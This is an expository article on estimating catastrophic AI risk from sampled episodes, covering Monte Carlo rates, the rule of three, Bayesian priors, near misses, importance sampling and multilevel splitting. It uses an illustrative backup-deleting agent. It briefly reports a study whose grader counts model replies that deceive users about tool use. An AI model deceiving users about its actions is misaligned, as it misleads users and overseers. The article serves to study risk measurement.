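# Estimating catastrophic AI risk from sampled deployment outcomes without a trusted world model

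## What is being estimated, and what does a world model add?

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or losses in the billions of dollars. Estimating it means putting numbers on how likely such harm is and how large it would be. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities that grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants, describes the goal of any risk assessment in the same terms, severity and likelihood. It names quantitative risk assessment for AI as an important open area of research.

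Engineers usually estimate the risk of rare accidents from a description of the machine and its surroundings: which parts can fail, how often, and what happens when they do. AI systems now write code, operate other software and talk to the public, and nobody can describe those surroundings well enough to calculate the risk this way. The other way to estimate it is to run the system many times, or watch it in use, and count what happens.

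### Episodes, harm and exposure

An episode is one complete run of an AI system, such as a conversation, a car journey, or a task that an agent (an AI system that acts on its own through other software) carries out. For example, a company might let an agent change settings in its computer systems. In one episode, an employee asks the agent to cut storage costs. The agent reduces how long the company keeps its backups from thirty days to one, then reports that the task is done.

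Every episode causes some amount of harm, H, which is zero or more in a chosen unit such as dollars or deaths. An episode counts as a catastrophe if H exceeds a level c, the catastrophe threshold. Choosing c is a policy decision. SB 53, California's law on large AI developers (California, 2025), sets its threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident, and covers only certain kinds of conduct by the AI model. One incident under the law could span many episodes, so an analyst who uses the legal figure still has to decide how to divide the harm among them.

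The catastrophe rate is the probability that one episode crosses the threshold:

p = P(H > c)

The probability p accounts for everything that varies between episodes: the situation the system meets, the random choices in its output, and the way its surroundings respond. The deployment distribution gives the probability of each situation and episode in real use. A change of customers can therefore change p even if the AI system stays the same. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) work on a narrower quantity called the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one fixed input makes a language model produce a given unwanted behaviour. The overall rate of the behaviour is the average of this chance over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in deployment.

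Expected harm, E[H], is the average harm per episode, and it splits into an ordinary part and a catastrophic part:

E[H] = (1 − p) · E[H | H ≤ c] + p · E[H | H > c]

Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary episodes cost $1 each on average, catastrophes cost $2 billion each, and the probability p of a catastrophe is one in a million per episode. The expected cost per episode is then $2,000 from catastrophes plus $1 from ordinary episodes. But a record of 10,000 episodes has a 99% chance of containing no catastrophe, and its average cost will then be near $1. The sample mean is unbiased but nearly always too low by a factor of about 2,000, which is a good reason to estimate the rate and the size of catastrophes separately.

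Exposure is the number of episodes, n, over which someone runs the risk. If the episodes are independent and all have the same p, the chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million, a thousand episodes give about a 0.1% chance of at least one catastrophe. A million episodes give a 63% chance. This is below 100% even though the expected number of catastrophes is exactly one, because that average includes cases with no catastrophes and cases with several. At a billion episodes, the expected number is a thousand, and the chance of seeing none is around 1 in 10^434. Very small rates therefore matter when exposure is this large. Yang and colleagues point out that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, a failure with a probability of one in a billion can still happen many times.

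### Counting catastrophes

The simplest way to estimate p is to draw m episodes at random from the deployment distribution and take the share that were catastrophes. Write I₁ = 1 if the first episode crossed the threshold and I₁ = 0 if it did not, and so on for the rest. The Monte Carlo estimate is

p̂ = (I₁ + I₂ + … + I_m) / m

and its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is √(p(1 − p)/m). Nothing in either formula refers to how the catastrophes came about. An analyst can use them on a system whose workings and surroundings are a complete mystery, and the number of episodes needed does not grow with the complexity of the environment. No other method in this field asks for so little understanding.

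Estimating p from the fraction of sampled episodes that end in catastrophe takes many episodes when p is small, because the standard error as a fraction of p is about 1/√(mp), where m is the number of episodes. If p is one in a million, a million episodes give a standard error as large as p, and reducing it to a tenth of p takes a hundred million. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) give the same estimator for control-system failures and call it inefficient for rare ones. Yang and colleagues likewise expect one hit per 1/p ordinary runs. If the sample contains no catastrophes, p̂ is zero, and so is the standard error computed by substituting p̂ for p. Such a sample still puts an upper bound on p, but finding it requires a different calculation.

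### The command and the damage

All this assumes that someone can look at an episode and tell whether H was above c. In the backup example, that is the hard part. The log records the bad command within seconds, but any damage comes three weeks later, when a disk fails and the company finds that its only copy of the customer records is corrupt. There may also be no damage, either because the disk never fails or because an engineer kept a second copy.

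In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who draws inputs independently from a fixed deployment distribution, runs the system on each, and applies a function that returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The function takes the system's output, which may be a single answer or an agent's full trajectory with its log of tool calls. They require this output to contain enough information to tell whether a failure occurred and, because they want to know when a failure is of a new kind, whether two outputs belong to the same class of failure. A log is enough to tell that an agent shortened the backup period, but not that the company later lost its customer records, because the log stops before the loss.

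The event definitions in Yang and colleagues have the same gap. Their indicator is a function of the text that the model generates, and one of their examples is whether an agent issued a combination of tool calls that deleted important data. The text contains the calls, but whether the data were important or recoverable depends on facts about the company.

Write B for "the agent gave a bad command" and C for "a catastrophe followed". Then

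p = P(B) · P(C | B) + P(not B) · P(C | not B)

Counting commands gives only P(B). Suppose the agent gives a bad command in one episode out of 10,000. The first term is one in a million if one bad command in 100 ends in catastrophe, but one in 100 million if only one in 10,000 does, and the log looks the same in both cases. The second term is even harder to estimate from logs because it covers episodes in which every command looked harmless. For example, the agent might rename a server, and the nightly backup job, which still uses the old name, would stop running without an error message.

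A low rate of bad commands is still worth having. For some harms, such as a message that gives away a password, the output leads so directly to the damage that the difference between them hardly matters. But for most of what people mean by catastrophe, much more has to happen between the output and the damage.

### Observed, simulated and calculated

Observed episodes come from real use. The company's actual disks, staff and customers determine what follows from each command, so no one has to model them. The drawbacks are that any harm is real, that it may appear late and need tracing back to the episode that caused it, and that a new system has no observed episodes yet.

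In a simulated episode, the AI system is real and some or all of its surroundings are artificial. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents this way. It runs batches of 100 trajectories in under ten minutes. The agent chooses which tools to call and in what order, but tools that would change stored records return made-up responses in the right format, and the simulation "deliberately stops at the tool boundary". The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. They could not have caught a correct-looking call with a disastrous effect, because calls have no effect in the simulation. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) combine real and simulated material in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, have a candidate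 model write the next reply, and count misbehaviour using a grading model that labels only that reply. The count includes replies that deceive the user about the model's use of tools, but not what the user does as a result.

A simulator that goes past the tool boundary has to generate consequences, and the analyst then needs to know how likely each sequence of events is. Lipkis and Agogino treat an episode as a sequence of random disturbances in the environment, and a failure as a property of the physical states that result. They can define failure by outcome because they have a simulation that turns disturbances into states. According to a Stanford AI Lab post on black-box safety validation, estimating a failure probability also requires a model of which disturbances are likely, built from expert knowledge or learned from real-world data.

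An analyst can calculate the probability of an accident without observing whole episodes. For data loss, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that the agent shortens the backup period, that nobody notices in time, that the storage fails meanwhile, and that no other copy exists, each conditional on the steps before it. Companies can often measure these factors separately, so this method can estimate the probability of an accident that has never occurred. The estimate will be wrong if the analyst leaves out a way the data could be lost.

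### What a world model supplies

A world model describes what would happen in the environment after each action of the AI system. It may be a simulator, a set of equations or a diagram of failure sequences, and it may give probabilities or a single result. In the backup example, it supplies P(C | B), the probability of the damage given the command.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build a whole approach to safety on this step. They want a world model, a specification that states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification relative to the model. Take the world model away and a specification can only relate inputs to outputs. "Never shorten the backup period when the request is about cost" remains checkable. "Never cause the loss of customer records" does not,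 since it relates an input to an outcome in the world. The paper ranks world models on a scale:

- Level 0: no explicit world model.
- Level 1: a black-box simulator learned from data.
- Level 2: a learned generator of causal models (models of what would change if someone intervened), which people can test by checking how much credence it gives to models from the scientific literature.
- Level 3: causal models that human experts have audited in full.
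- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no world model again, because the specification holds in all possible worlds.

Level 5 suits few of the claims that matter here, because it requires a claim to hold in every possible world. An agent might never emit a certain command whatever the company's systems are like, but no one can guarantee that the customer records survive in every possible world, because in some of them the disks all fail on the same day.

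ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the plan for a related research programme funded by the British government, includes AI systems that estimate conditional probabilities with respect to a world model, of the same form as P(C | B). The programme at first asked for sound bounds on these probabilities, but now also accepts estimates that are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit, if the method includes adversarial training.

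A world model is trusted, for the purpose of estimating risk, if there are independent grounds for believing that its errors are too small to change the estimate. Independent grounds come from neither the model itself nor the data it was fitted to. To get them, the company could restore its systems from backup in a drill and compare the result with the model's prediction, take disk failure rates from separate records, and have an outsider look for copies and dependencies that the model leaves out. Even small errors can matter. A model that mishandles one episode in a thousand would look excellent in any ordinary test, but it could still put p at one in a million when the true value is one in a thousand.

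Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that good prediction is not sufficient either. Safety assurance also needs explicit assumptions, stated uncertainty, causal structure and known operating limits, which learned world models typically leave out. In her example, a driving model has learned that poor visibility goes with collisions, but the engineer needs to know how safety changes if visibility itself gets worse. Similarly, a model trained on the company's backup history might learn that short backup periods go with few losses, because the teams that chose short periods were careful and kept a second copy elsewhere. It would then predict that the agent's change is safe for a team that has no second copy.

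People disagree about whether anyone can build a trusted model of a wide environment. In the forum discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one commenter thought it very likely unworkable. A model that lets safe code through and stops code with an undiscovered security hole has to tell the two apart, which probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has. The response was that the model need only predict the variables in the safety specification, much as an engineer can prove that a bridge will withstand a given earthquake without modelling the climate. The sceptic replied that arbitrary intermediate events can affect those variables, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything. The difficulty depends largely on the specification. A rule that the agent never writes to the backup server requires little more than a map of the network. But a catastrophe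 threshold is defined in deaths or dollars, which result from a long chain of events involving people, and for that kind of specification the sceptic's argument seems stronger.

### Independent sampling as a small world model

Calculation uses a world model, but counting may also depend on one of a sort. Vinayak Pathak raised the issue in the same discussion. He worried about guarantees that hold only inside a model, and said he would prefer something like the results of learning theory, which hold for any data distribution that stays the same between training and testing. Then he wondered whether that condition might itself be the world model. The reply was that one could perhaps see it that way, since the assumption that inputs are independent and identically distributed is a "world model" of a sort, though a far less detailed one than the paper has in mind.

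Whether episodes are assumed to be independent can greatly change the estimated chance of a catastrophe. Suppose that the agents in a million episodes all depend on one piece of backup software. With probability 999 in 1,000 the software is sound and no episode can end in catastrophe. With probability 1 in 1,000 it has a flaw, and each episode then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Averaged over both cases, the catastrophe rate is one in a million per episode, so the expected number of catastrophes in a million episodes is one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.1%, whereas it would be 63% if the episodes were independent with the same average rate. If the software is flawed, however, about a thousand catastrophes are expected. An analyst could not distinguish the shared flaw from independent risks using a log of commands, or a long clean record from a period when the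 software was sound. The analyst would have to know, or assume, something about the company's systems. An evaluation of any method for estimating p should therefore identify which assumptions about the world the method relies on and whether anyone can check them.

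## What does a record without catastrophes prove?

If none of n episodes ended in catastrophe, the record rules out large values of the catastrophe rate p, because a system with a high rate would probably have had a catastrophe by now. The record doesn't justify believing that p is zero, even though zero is the Monte Carlo estimate.

### The 3/n bound

For independent episodes with the same catastrophe rate, the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)^n, gets smaller as p gets larger. By convention, analysts reject any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely, so the upper bound is the p that makes it exactly 5% likely:

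(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. After ten clean episodes the exact bound is 26% and the approximation is 30%, but after a thousand they differ by less than 1% of their value. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for more than 30 patients, as a reminder to surgeons who claimed zero deaths or even zero complications in keyhole operations.

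A million episodes without a catastrophe give an upper bound of three in a million on the catastrophe rate per episode. The record is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to roughly 3,000 catastrophes in the next billion episodes.

The 95% means that an analyst who always calculates the bound this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time, whatever the true p is. The probability that p is below 3/n for one particular system may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the analyst believed beforehand.

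The same reasoning works after k catastrophes in n episodes. The upper bound is then the p at which k or fewer would occur only 5% of the time, and the lower bound is the p at which k or more would occur only 5% of the time. Statisticians call this range an exact binomial interval because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when the count is near zero. One catastrophe in a million episodes gives a range for p from about one in 20 million to one in 210,000, a factor of about 90.

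All these bounds assume that somebody notices every catastrophe. If the company would notice only half of them, the bound after a clean record doubles to 6/n. Some harm, such as the lost customer records, takes weeks to appear, so the latest episodes cannot count as clean yet. If episodes share a hidden cause, as with the flawed backup software, a million of them may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones.

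### A clean million miles

Driving a million miles without a serious failure does not prove that a car fails less than once per million miles. A car that averages one serious failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. If ten developers each tested such a car for a million miles, we would expect three or four of them to see no serious failures.

Suppose an engineer thinks beforehand that the rate is equally likely to be one per million miles or one per ten million. The clean record has a 37% chance at the higher rate and a 90% chance at the lower one, so her confidence in the lower rate should rise only from 50% to 71%. The developer needs three million clean miles to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million miles.

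The required distances are far longer for deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

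A car that is safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. If its true fatality rate is 20% below the human rate, it has only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. To have a 95% chance, it would have to be about 58 times safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock therefore also considered tests that allow for deaths. To measure a fatality rate near the human one to within 20%, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. If they are 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing that they are safer takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If they are 5% safer, it takes 215 billion miles.

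Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disagrees, and concludes from crash data that millions of miles are typically enough to validate a "Vision Zero" target for fatal crashes. Sweden would need 1.9 billion because its fatal crash rate is already so low. Young objects in part that the RAND model used the normal distribution, but the figure of 275 million comes from the binomial formula. Kalra and Paddock did use a normal approximation for the figures in the billions, but those tests involve around a hundred deaths, enough for it to work well. A car with the same fatality rate as human drivers would get through ten million miles without a death 90% of the time, so a clean record of that length cannot by itself show that a car is safer than a human driver.

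### How much the prior decides

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution over p that represents what the analyst believed before seeing the record. One convenient family is Beta(a, b), which works as if the analyst had already seen a catastrophes in a + b episodes. After n clean episodes it becomes Beta(a, b + n), and the probability that the next episode is a catastrophe is

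a / (a + b + n)

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), makes every p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After a clean record, it gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that the uniform prior is not a neutral choice. Other priors that statisticians also call noninformative give much lower bounds from the same record, some of them arbitrarily close to zero. The uniform prior also puts half its weight on values of p above 50%, a belief hardly anyone holds about a rare accident.

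They recommend using what is already known. In their example, radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the risk of the old one. An analyst who expected the two agents to be about equally risky, and was 95% sure that the new one was less than five times as risky, would get an upper bound of 0.11%. Most of the difference comes from knowledge of the old agent, since 167 patients are too few to learn much from about a risk of this size.

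Nobody has a comparable figure for catastrophes caused by a new kind of AI agent, so the prior has to come from argument or from a model. The table shows how much the choice of prior changes the estimated chance that an agent's next billion episodes will all be clean. Every row assumes that the agent has already completed a million clean episodes and that episodes are independent given p.

| Belief about p before the record | Chance that the next billion episodes are all clean |
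|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.1% |
| Beta(½, ½), another common noninformative prior | 3% |
| 50% that p is zero, 50% that p is one in ten million | 52% |
| 50% that p is zero, otherwise every value is equally likely | 99.9999% |

The analyst in the last row and the analyst with the 52% forecast could not settle their disagreement by looking at the record again. The first ends up almost certain because a million clean episodes would be very unlikely under nearly every p above zero to which the prior gives substantial weight. The second learns almost nothing because the record can hardly test the specific small rate this analyst has in mind.

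Always using the upper bound does not solve the problem either, because a high value of p is not always the cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if the false-positive rate came from the rule of three, but 5.3% if it came from Winkler and colleagues' estimate of one in 14,000. Similarly, if the operators of an alarm that monitors an AI agent assume a pessimistic rate of false alarms, they will find it easier to dismiss a real one. Another response is conservative Bayesian inference, in which the analyst states only a few beliefs about p and then uses the worst prior that fits them.

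### Testing for ultra-high reliability

Engineers had this argument about aircraft software in the early 1990s. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what failure-free testing could contribute to such a claim. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and began with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of a further t hours without failure is then

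t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a clean period supports only about even odds of another clean period of the same length. For even odds of a billion clean hours, testers would first need to see a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine. The 0.1% in the table comes from the same formula, with episodes in place of hours.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, so they also ask what an observer would have to believe beforehand to be satisfied by a short test. In the two cases they work out, almost all the confidence has to come from that earlier belief. Suppose the system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it passes a thousand-hour test with no failures. In one case, the observer must already put that chance at 46% for the test to raise it to 50%. In the other, the observer must already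 put it at 49.9%.

They also considered other sources of such confidence, such as the developer's past success. If ten earlier products made by the same method all met the requirement, and the analyst began with no opinion, the next one has a probability of 11/12 of meeting it. That leaves a one in twelve chance that the product fails a requirement meant to make failure extremely unlikely, and the calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to justify the confidence required.

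Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for a failure is over a million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000. They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

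AI developers have an advantage here because they can run many conversations or agent tasks at once instead of waiting for real time to pass. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that a system that receives one input a month, but needs only a tenth of a second of testing per input, could be tested to the same standard in 16 days. They thought such systems were rare among those that control machinery. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that the main doubt is then about the test harness, which supplies the artificial surroundings, and the test oracle, which decides whether each result was correct. If the harness stops at the tool boundary, three billion clean episodes show that bad commands are rarer than one in a billion, but they don't establish that bound for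 p.

Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a universal numerical limit, although people often cite them for one. How much testing can prove depends on the system, the evidence available about it, and the money available. In 1993 they described another option, which is to design the software's surroundings so that it doesn't need to be ultra-reliable. British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

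### Two environments, one record

A cleverer statistical method cannot remove the limit. Consider a safe environment, in which p = 0, and a dangerous one, in which p = 1/(10n). An analyst observes n episodes in one of them and has to say which it is. In the safe environment the record is always clean. In the dangerous one it is clean with probability

(1 − 1/(10n))^n ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905

Any method that uses only the record has some probability q of returning "safe" when the record is clean. It is wrong with probability 1 − q in the safe environment and at least 0.905q in the dangerous one. Raising q reduces the first error but increases the second, so the larger error is smallest at q ≈ 0.525, where both are about 47.5%. Every method is therefore wrong at least 47.5% of the time in at least one of the two environments, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

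The difference between the safe and dangerous environments can matter a great deal. If n is a million, the dangerous environment has a catastrophe rate of one in ten million. A billion more episodes would lead to about 100 catastrophes there and none in the safe environment.

Butler and Finelli describe an engineering case with the same structure. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system takes a majority vote, so it fails only if at least two versions fail together. If each version fails about once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail independently, joint failures should happen on the order of once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes, so the true rate might be once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate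 the risk by a factor of around a thousand. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

### Near misses and lesser failures

The two-case argument applies to methods whose only data is whether each episode was a catastrophe. Real records can also include less serious events, such as a minor car crash or a shortened backup period that an engineer finds and restores before any disk fails. These events are far more common than catastrophes, so testers can measure their rates much sooner. In the figures that Kalra and Paddock use, American drivers had 190 reported crashes and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, against 1.09 deaths. To show that driverless cars are no worse than human drivers, testers would need 1.6 million miles without a crash or 3.9 million without an injury, compared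 with 275 million without a death.

Estimating deaths from crashes requires knowing how many deaths occur per crash. Human drivers have about one death per 174 reported crashes. Testers could estimate deaths by dividing driverless cars' crashes by 174 only if those cars had the same ratio, and they might not. A driverless car might avoid nearly all the low-speed bumps that make up much of the human total and still fail to recognise a pedestrian at night. Its crash rate would then look excellent without any improvement in its fatality rate.

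The earlier formula for bad commands also works for near misses. With N for "a near miss or something worse happened" and C for a catastrophe, as before,

p = P(N) · P(C | N) + P(C and not N)

Suppose a million clean episodes include 200 near misses, and assume for now that every catastrophe begins as a near miss, so the last term is zero. P(N) is then about 200 in a million. None of the 200 became a catastrophe, so the rule of three puts P(C | N) below 3/200. Multiplying the two gives three in a million, the same bound as before. Counting near misses doesn't tighten the bound because the record contains no more information about how often they escalate than about how often catastrophes occur.

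Counting near misses does help if P(C | N) comes from another source. If recovery drills and disk failure records show that one shortened backup period in 1,000 would end in a catastrophic loss, the estimate for p falls to one in five million, one-fifteenth of the bound. The company has then used a small world model of how its data gets lost. More near misses would raise the estimate. With the same P(C | N), 2,000 of them would mean ten times the risk, even though the count of catastrophes would still be zero.

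All this assumes that lesser failures share causes with catastrophes, and that the ratio between them is known and constant. That is more plausible for machines that wear out than for software. A steel beam usually bends or cracks before it breaks, and more load brings it closer to breaking. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity because it fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. Faults this rare give little warning, and a tester learns little about them by finding and fixing the common ones.

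Fixing the fault behind a near miss also changes the system that produced the record. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They think confidence in the fix can come only from running the system for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

How useful near misses are for estimating an AI agent's catastrophic risk depends on the kind of catastrophe. If an agent often issues risky deletions and engineers usually catch them, those near misses are informative about the risk of data loss, because the next disaster may well be a deletion that nobody caught. Near misses provide little evidence about failures such as an agent renaming a server and silently stopping the nightly backup, because the company would count that episode as clean until somebody needed the backup.

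## Can sampling be steered towards rare failures?

Estimating a catastrophe rate of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million episodes. At ten cents each, these would cost ten million dollars, and only about 100 of them would be catastrophes. Testers can avoid most of this cost by making failures more common in the test than in deployment, then correcting for the difference. The two main methods are importance sampling, which draws episodes from a different distribution, and multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones.

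### Importance sampling

Write f(x) for the probability of episode x in deployment, with I(x) = 1 if x is a catastrophe and 0 if not. The catastrophe rate p is the sum of f(x) · I(x) over all possible episodes. Now take some other distribution g, called the proposal, and multiply and divide by g(x):

p = Σ f(x) · I(x) = Σ g(x) · [f(x) / g(x)] · I(x)

The last sum is the average of w(x) · I(x) when episodes come from g, where the weight w(x) is f(x)/g(x). The tester therefore draws m episodes from g and calculates

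p̂ = [w(x₁) · I(x₁) + … + w(x_m) · I(x_m)] / m

This estimate is unbiased as long as g gives some probability to every catastrophe that could happen in deployment.

Suppose one request in 10,000 concerns backups, one in 100 of these ends in catastrophe, and no other request does. The catastrophe rate is then one in a million. If the tester makes half of the test requests about backups, each backup episode gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 0.5% of the test episodes are catastrophes, and multiplying 0.5% by 0.0002 gives the true rate of one in a million. Getting the standard error down to 10% of that rate takes about 20,000 episodes, compared with 100 million under ordinary sampling.

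The ideal proposal is the deployment distribution restricted to catastrophes:

g*(x) = f(x) · I(x) / p

Every draw from g* is a catastrophe with a weight of exactly p, so a single episode would give the right answer. Nobody can build this proposal beforehand, because the formula contains p, and drawing from g* requires knowing which episodes are catastrophes and how likely each one is. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how much worse a real proposal does. If r is the share of its draws that are catastrophes, then

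Var(p̂) / p² = (1/m) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here D measures how much the proposal distorts the relative probabilities of different catastrophes. It is zero if the proposal makes them all more likely by the same factor, as in the backup example. A tester can always increase r by concentrating on the failures that are easiest to produce, but this increases D and can make the estimate worse.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

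Suppose the company has a second problem that the tester doesn't know about. One request in 1,000 asks the agent to rename a server, and one in 250 of these requests silently stops the nightly backup and ends in catastrophe. This adds four in a million to the catastrophe rate, making the true rate five in a million. The tester's proposal concentrates on backup requests and includes a renaming request in only one episode in 100,000.

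A test of 20,000 episodes has a 99.9% chance of containing no renaming catastrophe. The tester then reports a rate of about one in a million with a standard error of 10%, although the true rate is five times higher.

The method is still unbiased because, in the other 0.08% of tests, a renaming catastrophe appears with a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 0.5%, a thousand times too high.

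This problem may not be visible in the sample. Yang and colleagues point out that the failures a proposal undersamples contribute most to the variance and are also the least likely to appear in the sample. The calculated standard error is therefore least reliable when the proposal is worst. Drawing half of the episodes from the deployment distribution keeps every weight at or below 2, which prevents the wild overestimates. But the chance of seeing a renaming catastrophe in 20,000 episodes is still only about 4%, the same as in a plain sample of 10,000.

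### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces the proposal with a score for how close an episode has come to catastrophe. The tester uses the score to define a series of events, each of which contains the next, from A₁, which is fairly common, to A₆, which is the catastrophe itself. Then

p = P(A₁) · P(A₂ | A₁) · P(A₃ | A₂) · P(A₄ | A₃) · P(A₅ | A₄) · P(A₆ | A₅)

If each of the six factors is 0.1, p is one in a million. The tester runs 10,000 episodes and finds the score that the top 1,000 reached. Those 1,000 episodes define A₁. The tester restarts each of them about ten times from the moment it reached that score, with fresh random choices from then on. This gives 10,000 episodes that all reach A₁, and the top tenth of them define A₂. After six rounds, the tester has run 60,000 episodes.

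If the draws within each round were independent, each factor would have a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000), or 0.0009. The relative standard error of the product would be √(6 × 0.0009), about 7%. Plain sampling would need around 185 million episodes to match that. For a catastrophe rate of one in a billion, splitting needs three more rounds, and the error rises to 9%. Real errors are larger because restarted episodes share earlier steps.

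Structural engineers have used a version called subset simulation for over two decades. It makes small random changes to the surviving cases instead of restarting them midway. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that measuring a probability of one in 100,000 takes about 100,000 samples with subset simulation and ten million with plain sampling.

The main difficulty with AI agents is scoring how close an episode came to failure. An agent either deletes important data or doesn't, and most episodes without a deletion show no sign of how close they came to one. Yang and colleagues note that the perfect score would be the probability of failure from the current point onwards. At the start of an episode that probability is p, so anyone who could compute the score would already know p. An imperfect score can miss a kind of failure. For example, if it counts only changes to backup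 settings, the tester will discard nearly all the renaming episodes in the first round.

The tester also needs to be able to restart an episode midway. A computer simulation can do this easily because it can save its state, but a company can't return its staff, customers and disks to an earlier state.

### From driving simulators to language models

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used importance sampling on AI agents that had learned by trial and error to control a simulated human body or drive a simulated car. To identify dangerous starting situations, they trained a failure predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which failed more often. This let them estimate failure rates in minutes to hours instead of days. But the predictor helps only if the finished agent fails in the same situations as the weaker versions.

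*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to the traffic around a driverless car on a simulated highway, which was 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and reported tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The team also drove a real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles.

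Both driving studies depend on a model of ordinary traffic. They weight each dangerous manoeuvre by its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test, and the real-traffic probability has to be estimated from driving data. If that estimate is half the true value for sudden braking, every crash that begins with sudden braking gets half the weight it should.

This problem does not arise for a language model's own output. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the exact probability of the whole reply. A tester with access to the model can therefore calculate f(x) for any reply instead of estimating it.

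### Random inputs and activation extrapolation

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on models small enough to find the true probabilities by brute force. Each input was a random string of tokens, such as unrelated English words or fragments of Python code. The event to estimate was the model choosing one particular target token as the most likely next token. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each type and picked targets with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to produce most of the targets even once.

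"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two forms of importance sampling. The first samples input tokens more often if they raise the model's score for a target output, and treats each position separately. The second takes a random walk through complete inputs, so it can find tokens that have an effect only in combination. Both have to find at least one input that produces the target output.

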